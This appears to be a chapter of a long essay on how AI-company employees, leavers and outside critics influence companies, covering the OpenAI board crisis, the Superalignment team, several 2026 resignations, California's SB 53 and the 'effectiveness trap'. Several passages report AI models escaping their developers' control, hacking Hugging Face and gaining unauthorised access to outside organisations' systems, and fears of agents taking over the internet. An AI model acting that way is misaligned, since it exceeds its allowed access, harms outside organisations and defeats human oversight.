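The most powerful use of exit so far had a different aim, which was to bring back a dismissed chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

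The employees' threat to quit was credible because nearly all of them would have left, they had somewhere to go, and the company would have been worth little without them. Equity usually discourages people from leaving, but here it strengthened the threat, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that the crisis had put in doubt.

Many of the signers did not think they were opposing safety. The board had explained very little, and a later review commissioned by OpenAI found that concerns about the safety of its products had not caused the dismissal. Even so, the revolt weakened the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Employees can change a company's direction in a few days, but they may use that power to protect its leader and the value of their shares.

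### The promise to the Superalignment team

Four months earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years.

People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the amount it had promised. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had been "sailing against the wind". Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

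The wording had made the promise easy to break. It covered four years, so nobody could show after one year that the company had broken it. It also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so if the total grew fourfold, the promised 20 per cent would be only 5 per cent of the new total. The team might have done better with a fixed amount every month and somebody outside the company to check it. Leike moved to Anthropic, and in 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

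### Practices, delays and direction

| Episode | Practices changed | Decisions delayed | Direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Pledge against weapons, until 2025 | None known | Google left the project, but the project continued |
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | None known | None known | Altman returned and most of the board left |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | A safety team, for less than a year | None known | None |
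| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Possibly outside evaluators at Anthropic | Possibly pauses in training | None by December 2026 |
| Warnings by Hubinger and Marks, 2026 | None traced | None traced | None traced |

Both changes of direction followed a demand that the employer or its board could meet at once, and in both cases some employees had resigned or were clearly ready to. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had more senior support than the Google protesters, but they addressed a government and made no threats. Five episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they fit Hirschman's theory well. They also suggest that Mara's ten testers would achieve more by jointly refusing to sign one report than by adding their names to a statement their chief executive had already signed.

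These cases are famous, but most influence inside a company is probably much less visible. If a tester persuades a manager to postpone a launch by three weeks, the company has little reason to announce it. So the public record may well understate what insiders achieve. It also leaves out employees who objected in a meeting, were overruled, and have never been free to talk about it.

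## What do people who quit, whistleblowers and outside critics change?

An employee who has lost an argument inside an AI company can resign and tell the public about it. She gives up her access and can no longer threaten to leave, but she can usually speak more freely, and people may take her more seriously because she made a sacrifice by leaving. She could instead stay in her job and report what she knows to the authorities. Other critics have never worked at the companies they criticize.

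### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who had to hide why he was leaving the Manhattan Project, Coxon could explain himself on the day he left. The Next Web reported that he was quitting the industry altogether.

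Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, but he thought their staff had different failings. According to Nolan, he said that people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that no rival would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

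In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He had no particular act of misconduct to report, only a prediction about where the race would lead. This makes him sound fair-minded, but it gave outsiders very little to check.

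He suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to Hajdari in *'A gamble with our lives'*, he thought agreements between American companies to slow down had become more viable after that summer's accidents. Having left himself, he closed by asking researchers still at the companies, including his former colleagues, whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind. He wrote that they could keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

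Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune (2026) put the count at over 150 million views by 10 September. The number of views may be higher than the number of viewers, since one person can see a post several times, and many of those who saw the posts will have scrolled past.

### How the companies answered

Anthropic made no statement at first. The fullest account of what came later, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), reports that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Individual staff said much more. Anthropic researchers Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton backed Coxon in public, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time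 called for extreme caution. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

They agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. The day before that interview, Amodei had published his essay calling for slower progress. In it he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that he believed it could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

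Amodei agreed with Coxon and also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, who can embarrass it. The blogger is therefore too harsh in concluding that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement changed nothing. But Coxon had objected to a private company deciding whether to take the gamble, and under Amodei's plan Anthropic still decides for itself until governments act.

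### The calls for a slowdown and the White House accord

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei's essay appeared on the morning of 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. An hour later Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The White House accord followed on 29 September, with Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia among its six signatories.

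Much of this was under way before Coxon resigned, so it can't all be credited to him. In July OpenAI's escaped models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Pacing the Frontier* also came out in July. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law against superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

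Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the Hugging Face attack. Neither depends on Coxon. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. His essay is 3,800 words long and commits the company to a new policy, so he probably began planning it before Coxon resigned.

Coxon may have affected the timing of the companies' appeal. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and legislators were soon begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and deal with it. Congressional elections were seven weeks away. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, Coxon helped give chief executives a reason to sound cautious that week.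 David Sacks, a former Trump official, also suspected the companies' motives. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was an attempt to capture the regulators or an election-season trick.

Coxon's connection to the accord is even weaker. Basu presents it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. Amodei told reporters it was only a start. The accord contains neither a ban nor a speed limit and leaves the decisions with the companies, so Coxon would not have got what he asked for even if he had brought it about alone.

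### Resignations with less effect, or a narrower one

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI and a whole series of connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, but he made no specific accusations against the company and no demands of it. His letter drew about a million views, and no change at Anthropic can be traced to it.

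Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI in the same month with a much more specific complaint. She resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and she feared that a company dependent on advertising would be tempted to use this information to manipulate them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she proposed alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users or placing people's data under independent control. OpenAI needed the money, and it did not adopt her proposals.

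Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, helped change how the company treated former employees in 2024. He resigned in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and within days OpenAI was releasing former employees from the agreement.

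Kokotajlo's objection succeeded partly for the same reasons as the Google protest over Project Maven. OpenAI could meet the demand at once and at little cost, whereas giving up advertising would have cost it a lot. Piper also had documents, so the company could not dispute the facts. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned the same week, which made the story harder to ignore.

The change was narrow, but it helped people who left later. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning early, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, which he accused of gambling with people's lives. Under the old terms, he might have had to choose between keeping those shares and making the accusation. He might have spoken out anyway, as Kokotajlo did, but fewer people will speak out if it costs them most of what they own.

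### Why Coxon's warning travelled further

Seniority does not explain who gets attention. Coxon was a junior researcher whom hardly anyone outside the field had heard of. Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and he wrote in a May 2024 post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post drew 6.1 million views. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, was far more eminent than either of them and later won a Nobel Prize.

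The timing was much better for Coxon. When Hinton left Google, the public was still marvelling at ChatGPT. Lichtenberg cites polling that shows opinion turning in February and March 2026 against data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Sharma resigned just as opinion began to turn. By the time Coxon resigned, AI systems had also broken into real companies, so his warning no longer sounded like science fiction.

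The other difference was that people still at the companies confirmed what Coxon said. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation. The blogger thinks the replies account for all of the posts' reach, but it's unclear from the evidence, because the posts were already spreading when Hubinger replied. Coxon had also prepared well, with the Wall Street Journal publishing an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post.

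A warning can reach a large audience whether or not it is true. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. The replies from serving staff are better evidence than the view count, but mainly of what those staff believe. They show that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately, without showing whether the fears are justified.

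The size of his audience probably depended more on timing than on confirmation, which mattered more for his credibility. Someone considering resigning can do little about the public mood, but she can ask colleagues beforehand whether they would support her account. Asking may expose both her and them.

### Reporting to the authorities while employed

Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some employees had evidently spoken up without success. A law that lets such people go to the authorities without losing their jobs could have brought their warnings to someone with more power in time to act.

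California has had such a law since January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, and from making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has the power to investigate.

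To be protected, an employee who reports a company must have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

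Suppose Mara's tests show that a new model can evade the company's controls and attack a power grid, and the chief executive releases it anyway. She could report this, and sue if he dismissed her for it. She would first have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Its directors normally see these reports every quarter, but the act does not require the company to pass a report to an officer accused in it.

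She could not use the act to report that her chief executive thinks an AI takeover would be acceptable, because his opinion breaks no law and by itself poses no specific danger. But if the company published a framework promising to delay any model that failed her tests, and then released a model that had failed, she could report a violation. The act lets developers write their own frameworks, so staff have little to report if their company makes few promises.

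The act has several other limits:

- **Who counts.** The special protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Mara qualifies. Contractors do not, and a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably would not have qualified either. Another California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking, but racing towards superintelligence is legal.
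- **Whom they can tell.** It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or posts on X. Coxon could not have published his warning and relied on the act to keep his job.
- **What happens next.** The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation of the act's safety rules, which is trivial for companies worth hundreds of billions. The act gives the state no power to halt a release.

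The attorney general does not have to start publishing yearly summaries of these reports until 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how many employees have used the act or what came of it. An employee can report under the act and keep the access she would lose by resigning, but the public may never learn what she said.

### Critics who never worked at the companies

Outsiders asked for a slowdown long before the chief executives did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from such weak models. His argument is reasonable, but companies could keep making it until it is too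 late to slow down.

Campaigners have done better when somebody with legal power took up their cause. OpenAI began as a charity, and in December 2024 it announced a plan to free its business from the charity's control. Campaign groups, academics and former employees urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI said the charity would keep control. Some campaigners thought the final arrangement left that control weak, but it still affected who governs a leading AI company, which few employَees' protests have done. Campaigners also contributed to SB 53, which advocacy groups sponsored after California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024.

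Local opponents of data centres have probably obstructed the industry more than anyone else. They blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a tally reported by Lichtenberg. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Companies need land and permits, so local opponents can obstruct them without knowing how the models work. But most of these opponents are not trying to prevent a takeover by AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 per cent of people were worried about electricity prices. A company could satisfy many opponents by paying their electricity bills or building abroad, without making its models any safer.

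Other campaigns have yet to win anything. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The movement wants much the same thing as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* and can pressure politicians in ways that employees cannot, but it is too new to judge.

Independent researchers influence companies through what they discover. Amodei based his description of the Hugging Face attack partly on an investigation by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, and the attack was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. This link between evidence and a chief executive's decision is clearer than any found for Coxon. But researchers have limited access. They can study released models with some freedom, but need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models or training methods.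 Shayne Longpre and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that even people who test public models risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because companies' terms of service often forbid the methods they use.

The evaluators Anthropic now admits have much less of this difficulty, but they depend on the company to let them in, at least until a law requires it to. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Karpf needs no inside knowledge to criticise a company's incentives, and he has no shares or colleagues to protect. But a critic like him cannot say whether a particular model is safe to release, and a company can always reply that he has not seen its tests.

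### An economic model of exit and voice

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales turned Albert Hirschman's choice between exit and voice into a mathematical model in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). They asked whether investors who dislike what a company does should sell their shares or keep them and vote.

In the model, a company harms other people but could stop at some cost to its shareholders. Its managers try to maximise its market value unless the shareholders vote to overrule them. Investors care mainly about money, but some also care a little about what happens to everyone else. They care about results, not about avoiding personal involvement in the harm. Each votes as though her vote would decide the outcome.

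Let *h* be the harm that the company would avoid, *c* the cost of avoiding it, *s* the investor's share of the company, and *w* the weight she gives to other people's interests. She votes to stop the harm if

**w × [h − (1 − s) × c] > s × c**

The left side takes the benefit to everyone else, subtracts what the other shareholders pay, and multiplies the result by how much she cares about them. The right side is her own loss. If she owns a tiny part of the company, that loss is close to zero, and she votes to stop the harm whenever *h* is greater than *c*.

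Suppose stopping costs $10 million and prevents $15 million of harm. An investor who owns one millionth of the company would lose $10, while other people would gain about $5 million on balance. Even if she values a stranger's dollar only a thousandth as much as her own, that gain is worth $5,000 to her, so she votes to stop. If most shareholders are like her, the company stops.

Selling works less well than voting. When a responsible investor sells, somebody who cares only about money buys the shares at a slight discount. If enough people sell to reduce the company's value by $4 million, its managers will still prefer that loss to spending $10 million. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voice (voting) achieves the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly responsible, while exit (selling) does so only if everybody is significantly responsible. If most investors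 are selfish, the responsible ones will lose the vote, and exit works better than voice, though still imperfectly.

This doesn't prove that Mara should stay, because the result depends on having a vote and she has none. An investor gives up $10 only if her side wins, but Mara may lose a promotion for objecting whether or not she succeeds. Suppose she cares about other people as much as the investor does, and her objection has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the same $5 million gain. Objecting is then worth $50 to her, so losing a promotion worth $20,000 would easily deter her. Slight concern is enough for a voter, but an employee needs much stronger concern or much larger stakes. Mara has both, though many of her colleagues may not.

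Her financial interest also differs from the investor's. The model works best for people who own small pieces of many companies, whereas an AI researcher may have most of her wealth in one. But her exit can do more than an investor's. When a shareholder sells, a buyer takes over the shares at once and the company's operations are unaffected, but a company that loses a scarce researcher goes without her work until it finds somebody else. She can also tell the public what she saw, while a sale of shares reveals very little.

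In the model, the harm stops if the company stops causing it. But if an AI company slows down while its rivals do not, the danger may hardly fall, so *h* could be close to zero even for people who would give up a great deal to reduce it. An agreement between companies, or a law, would restore the vote's effect on the danger.

### Employees, leavers and outsiders compared

| | Employees | People who quit | Outside critics |
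|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models and internal debates | What they remember, which soon goes out of date | Public models and documents, unless a company lets them in |
| Credibility | High when they criticise their employer | Higher if they gave up money, lower if they served briefly or seem bitter | Independent, but companies can say they lack the facts |
| Freedom to speak | Depends on the employer, with some legal protection for reports to authorities | Wide, but duties of confidentiality remain | Almost complete |
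| Clearest effect so far | Google's withdrawal from Project Maven | The end of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms | OpenAI's charity keeping control, and delays to data centres |

Employees have the best access, but the public hears little of what they know. People who quit can say more, but only once with full effect, because their knowledge starts going out of date the day they leave. New models appear every few months, so a year after his resignation Coxon will know little about Anthropic's current systems. Outsiders can campaign for years and can go to courts, legislatures and planning boards.

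Each clear success in the table also relied on help from another group or someone with formal power. Kokotajlo needed a journalist, and the campaigners against OpenAI's plan needed two attorneys general as well as former employees who knew the company. At Google, some employees resigned while thousands of others protested from inside. Coxon had a huge audience and the support of colleagues with access, but nobody who could impose a ban took up his demand for one. Sanders came closest, but he had proposed his bill before Coxon resigned.

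## How does staying to moderate turn into enabling?

Employees have access that outsiders lack, so someone who stays to moderate has good reason to protect it. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how fear of losing access silenced officials during the Vietnam War. Thomson had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and wanted to explain how able and decent men had produced a policy he considered disastrous.

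### Saving influence for a later fight

Thomson wrote that an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mysterious combination of training, style and connections. An official who objected too often might lose it, so the temptation to give way on one issue to have more influence on the next was overwhelming. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It kept people from speaking out inside the government, and from resigning and speaking out afterwards. It affected rich and famous men whose place in history was secure, as well as young men with careers to make.

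Staying to moderate can turn into enabling because each decision to wait can be reasonable. Suppose that every year Mara's company builds a model twice as dangerous as the last, and the chance of the chief executive listening to her falls by a quarter. An objection next year is then worth 1.5 times as much as one now (2 × 0.75), so she waits. The calculation is the same every year, so she could retire without ever having objected.

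Waiting to object is sometimes right. A tester who lets a small fault pass and then stops a serious one has used her influence well. But her waiting has probably turned into enabling if she can't say what kind of fault she would oppose, or if that fault has appeared and she has let it pass and picked another to oppose later.

People who do object can be neutralised too, in a way Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had given the opposing case a full hearing, and the war kept growing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".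 Thomson admitted he had enjoyed being his own employer's "favorite dove". Leaders have domesticated a dissenter if they always invite her to speak but never change a decision because of what she says.

This account comes from one participant, Thomson, who was guessing at what Ball felt. He also conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. His best evidence that silence did harm comes from the summer of 1964, when Johnson asked his advisers for the widest possible range of options. They gave him one serious option, bombing North Vietnam, and two that nobody could have chosen. Thomson believed that a president with Johnson's election victory behind him could have reduced the American commitment instead. If he was right, the advisers held back their doubts even though Johnson had asked for alternatives.

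### Making a harmful measure workable

In *Response*, Erica Newland (2021) tests Luban's defence of staying against her own experience at the US Justice Department. In August 2016 she joined its Office of Legal Counsel, which checks whether proposed presidential actions are lawful. By custom, presidents issue only executive orders that the office has approved. When Donald Trump won the election that November, she expected terrible things of his administration but stayed because she feared what her replacement would do. She stresses that his administration was not at all equivalent to the Nazi regime.

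For the first year she sought out the most troubling assignments, because they gave her the best chance to take proposals she considered cruel and unlawful and make them a little less so. She thought the people affected would not care whether her hands were clean. She argued with the political appointees above her and occasionally yelled at them. They argued back, which she took as a sign that she had room to resist.

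Her edits reduced the immediate harm of the orders, but they also made them "more palatable to the courts". An invented example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Assume that an order harms nobody if a court strikes it down:

| | People harmed if the order stands | Chance that it stands | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 100,000 | 30 per cent | 30,000 |
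| Edited order | 60,000 | 80 per cent | 48,000 |

The lawyer who edited this order could truthfully say she had spared 40,000 people, but she would have raised the expected harm by 18,000, because the original would probably have failed. Her edits would reduce the expected harm only if the edited order had less than a 50 per cent chance of surviving.

Newland knew at the time that her edits had this effect. She accepted it because her oath required her to oppose clearly unlawful actions, and because she believed that an office that still cared about legality would help restrain the administration. In 2018, the department gave her and a few colleagues the Attorney General's Distinguished Service Award. She received it for her work on executive orders, and she concluded that she could have resisted much more than she had.

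She left that autumn. By then she felt she had used up her influence, and she found it harder to tell which fights were worth having. Her cynicism was turning into numbness. Even so, she did not yet think staying had been a mistake. She thanked trusted colleagues for remaining and advised others to stay if they felt they were making a difference.

The 2020 election changed Newland's mind. Trump's campaign sued to overturn the result without help from skilled government lawyers or leading private firms, and even Republican judges rejected its claims. Newland decided that competent lawyers like her had previously supplied the legal skill the campaign now lacked, starting in early 2017, when Trump's hold on his party was weakest and he most needed to look respectable. She now believes that lawyers in offices like hers should have resigned together at the start. She exempts some others in the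 department, such as prosecutors pursuing ordinary Medicare fraud.

Newland's testimony about her edits is credible because it counts against her. Her conclusion about resignation is less certain. Asking a court to overturn an election is much harder than defending an executive order, so the campaign might have lost even with excellent lawyers. An administration also has years to replace the staff who leave. Newland admits that a collective resignation would have been hard to organize, since many of her colleagues had planned their whole careers at the department. If she had resigned alone, somebody else could have made similar edits.

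A moderate proposal can also be adopted alongside the harsh one it was meant to replace. According to Thomson, in late 1964 and early 1965 some officials who opposed bombing North Vietnam suggested sending ground troops to the South, to give the United States something to bargain with. Others who dreaded a land war suggested bombing, to force early negotiations. By late 1965 the United States was doing both, and no negotiations were in sight.

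A measure that succeeds because of a mitigator's improvements is a sign of enabling, in a company as in a courtroom. Suppose a fault in a new model would have delayed its release by six months, and Mara helps her company fix it in a week. She should count the lost delay against the repair. If the company would have released the faulty model on schedule anyway, her repair is simply a gain.

### Lending a good name

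The effect of Newland's edits didn't depend on her reputation. But a respected professional can also strengthen an organisation just by being seen to work there. Luban mainly discussed this danger's effect on the people around an official. In *Response*, another reply to his article, Bilsky and Davidson (2021) argue that he focuses too much on individuals and so misses how a regime keeps power.

A regime needs the public to comply and businesses to cooperate, and sometimes it needs foreign money. Courts, statutes and reputable legal advisers help it get these by making its rule look orderly and restrained. Bilsky and Davidson draw on Ernst Fraenkel, a German-Jewish lawyer who described Nazi Germany as a "dual state". Ordinary law still protected property and contracts in one part, while officials in the other did as they pleased to anyone they regarded as a threat and could take over a case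 from the ordinary courts at any time. Lawyers who kept the orderly part running made the whole regime more stable.

Bilsky and Davidson suggest that Lösener's narrower definition of a Jew may have prevented a revolt, since a broader law would have given many more Germans a reason to oppose it. Lösener had made a similar argument to his superiors, which makes the suggestion more plausible. They also suggest that Moltke's department, with its well-regarded lawyers, may have helped soldiers and the public believe that the army was not committing atrocities systematically. Swiss banks might have lent less to a government that ruled openly by force.

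Bilsky and Davidson put most of these points as questions and do not estimate how large the effects were. They also do not conclude that every lawyer should leave. Courts can make a regime look lawful only if they have some independence, and that independence gives lawyers openings to resist. Fraenkel used these openings from outside the government. He defended political prisoners in the ordinary courts, and sometimes advised clients to confess to things they had not done, because a prison sentence could keep them out of a concentration camp. He also wrote in secret about how the regime worked and published *The Dual State* abroad in 1941.

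Luban could answer that he had already weighed this harm against the good both men did. He could add that an analysis of the whole regime does not tell one official what to do. If that official resigns, few others will join him, the ministry will look almost as respectable, and the people he could have saved will lose their protector. Luban has some evidence in Moltke's case. If even Reck-Malleczewen had not heard of Moltke's legal work, it can hardly have reassured the wider public, though it might have reassured soldiers.

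This answer is weaker for Lösener, because everyone in Germany knew about the Nuremberg Laws. Nobody can measure how much respectable lawyers strengthened the regime, but the effect may not have been small. Luban is probably right that a single resignation would have changed little, but as Bilsky and Davidson point out, he barely examines a large part of the harm.

The Vietnam War provides more direct evidence, because the US government deliberately used doubters to answer its critics. Officials thought people with their own doubts could best calm doubting intellectuals. One of Thomson's White House colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. He drafted replies to important critics and met delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. His orders were to keep them away from the busy policy-makers, most of whom had no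 doubts. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

An insider should notice what her leaders use her for. If the chief executive sends her to meet worried customers but leaves her out of the meeting that sets the release date, he values her reputation more than her advice. The leaders of the American Psychological Association did something similar when they cited dissenters' approval to defend weak rules.

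### A change in the insider's own judgement

People who stay may also come to accept what they meant to resist. Thomson observed that a person who takes part in a decision gains a stake in it, and that the stake grows with each further decision, because changing course would mean admitting that all the earlier ones were wrong.

Bilsky and Davidson give the example of Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated corruption in the concentration camps and thought of himself as devoted to justice. He persuaded himself that the execution of 8,000 Soviet prisoners of war at Buchenwald was a lawful killing. When he discovered the gas chambers, he considered telling the foreign press. He decided he would achieve more by staying in his post and charging the men who ran them with corruption, but this plan to undermine the camps from within failed.

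This kind of change is not inevitable. Luban suspects that continuing to resist kept Lösener's and Moltke's judgement firm, because people who speak up have to rehearse their reasons and would be embarrassed to retreat. The sign of such a change is that someone accepts, without learning any new facts, something she once said would make her leave, and she may be the last to notice.

### Do safety teams give AI companies cover?

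Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most powerful AI. She accuses safety researchers at AI companies of nearly everything described above. In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said that nobody who is serious about safety could work at Anthropic.

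Elmore also accuses safety staff of reassuring their colleagues. When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite his doubts, she called him a sellout. She thinks that hiring someone so widely liked made many employees feel they must have done the right thing too. She observes the company from outside, but her impression fits Luban's account of how colleagues reassure one another.

Openly expressing misgivings can also make outsiders more lenient. The interviewer in *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recalls that he at first thought Carlsmith's long and anguished explanation deserved some understanding. Elmore's one-word verdict made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. He is only one reader, but his initial sympathy is the reaction critics worry about.

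The charge about recruits has better support, because Amodei himself says that responsible practices helped Anthropic hire. Some of the people a good safety team attracts will make the company's models more powerful. But Amodei also thinks rivals took those practices more seriously because they were losing applicants. Anthropic's reputation may therefore have both drawn talent into the race and improved practices at other companies, and his account does not show which effect was larger.

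A safety team could reassure investors and the public in the same way, or help a company argue that it needs no stricter law. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic said that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. This doesn't show that Anthropic was using its safety staff as cover, because a company that simply had good safeguards would say the same. To prove that a safety team has provided cover, critics would need to find an investor who put in money, or a legislator who dropped a bill, because of the team. At present, critics are inferring this from what companies have an interest in doing.

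Elmore also told Shapira that the results of technical safety research are more likely to help make AI more capable than to make it safe. This is reasonable for some kinds of work, such as making a model reliably do what its users ask, which makes it less dangerous in some ways but also easier to sell. The claim is much less convincing for a test that catches a model deceiving its developers, which mainly gives people a reason to hold the model back. Elmore asserts that the harm usually outweighs the benefit, but checking this would require going through the research project by project.

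Her most specific criticism concerns Evan Hubinger, who helped to write Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy. She says he argued to her that conditional commitments were the way to control the danger, then stayed after Anthropic dropped its commitments twice. The company did abandon one commitment in February 2026. Staying after the company dropped the commitments he had argued for looks much like the effectiveness trap. But Hubinger publicly criticised Anthropic's lack of a plan in September 2026, which someone trying to preserve his influence probably would not have done.

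Defenders of safety staff rely heavily on warnings of this kind, which the company's critics also quote. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* notes that researchers at the leading companies also produce some of the most important technical studies. If everyone with a conscience had left years ago, the remaining staff would have had less reason to look for dangerous behaviour, and fewer would have been willing to report it.

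These public warnings and studies are good evidence that insiders supply information. There is much weaker evidence that this information has made AI safer, since no change of practice can be traced to what Hubinger and Marks said that September. Critics can also reply that people who leave also give warnings, as Coxon did, and that a law could force companies to disclose what the public now learns only from brave employees. Until such a law exists, outsiders depend on those employees for much of what they know.

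Elmore's remarks show how hard it is to tell influence from domestication. In a post called *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she wrote that people were deluded to think they could change an AI company's agenda or values from inside. But she told Shapira she suspected that Anthropic made some of its moves, such as talking about the option of a pause, to appease its employees. If she is right, the employees have some influence. But the company may also be treating them as Johnson's government treated Ball, by listening to them just enough to keep them from quitting. The test of a promise to consider a pause is whether the company later slows down or keeps every release on schedule.

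One reader who replied to Elmore's post was unsure whether she was right, but thought most people in their community deferred to others because they were poorly placed to judge whether someone could improve a company from within. If such deference is common, each respected person who joins an AI company makes it easier for the next to do so without examining the case for joining.

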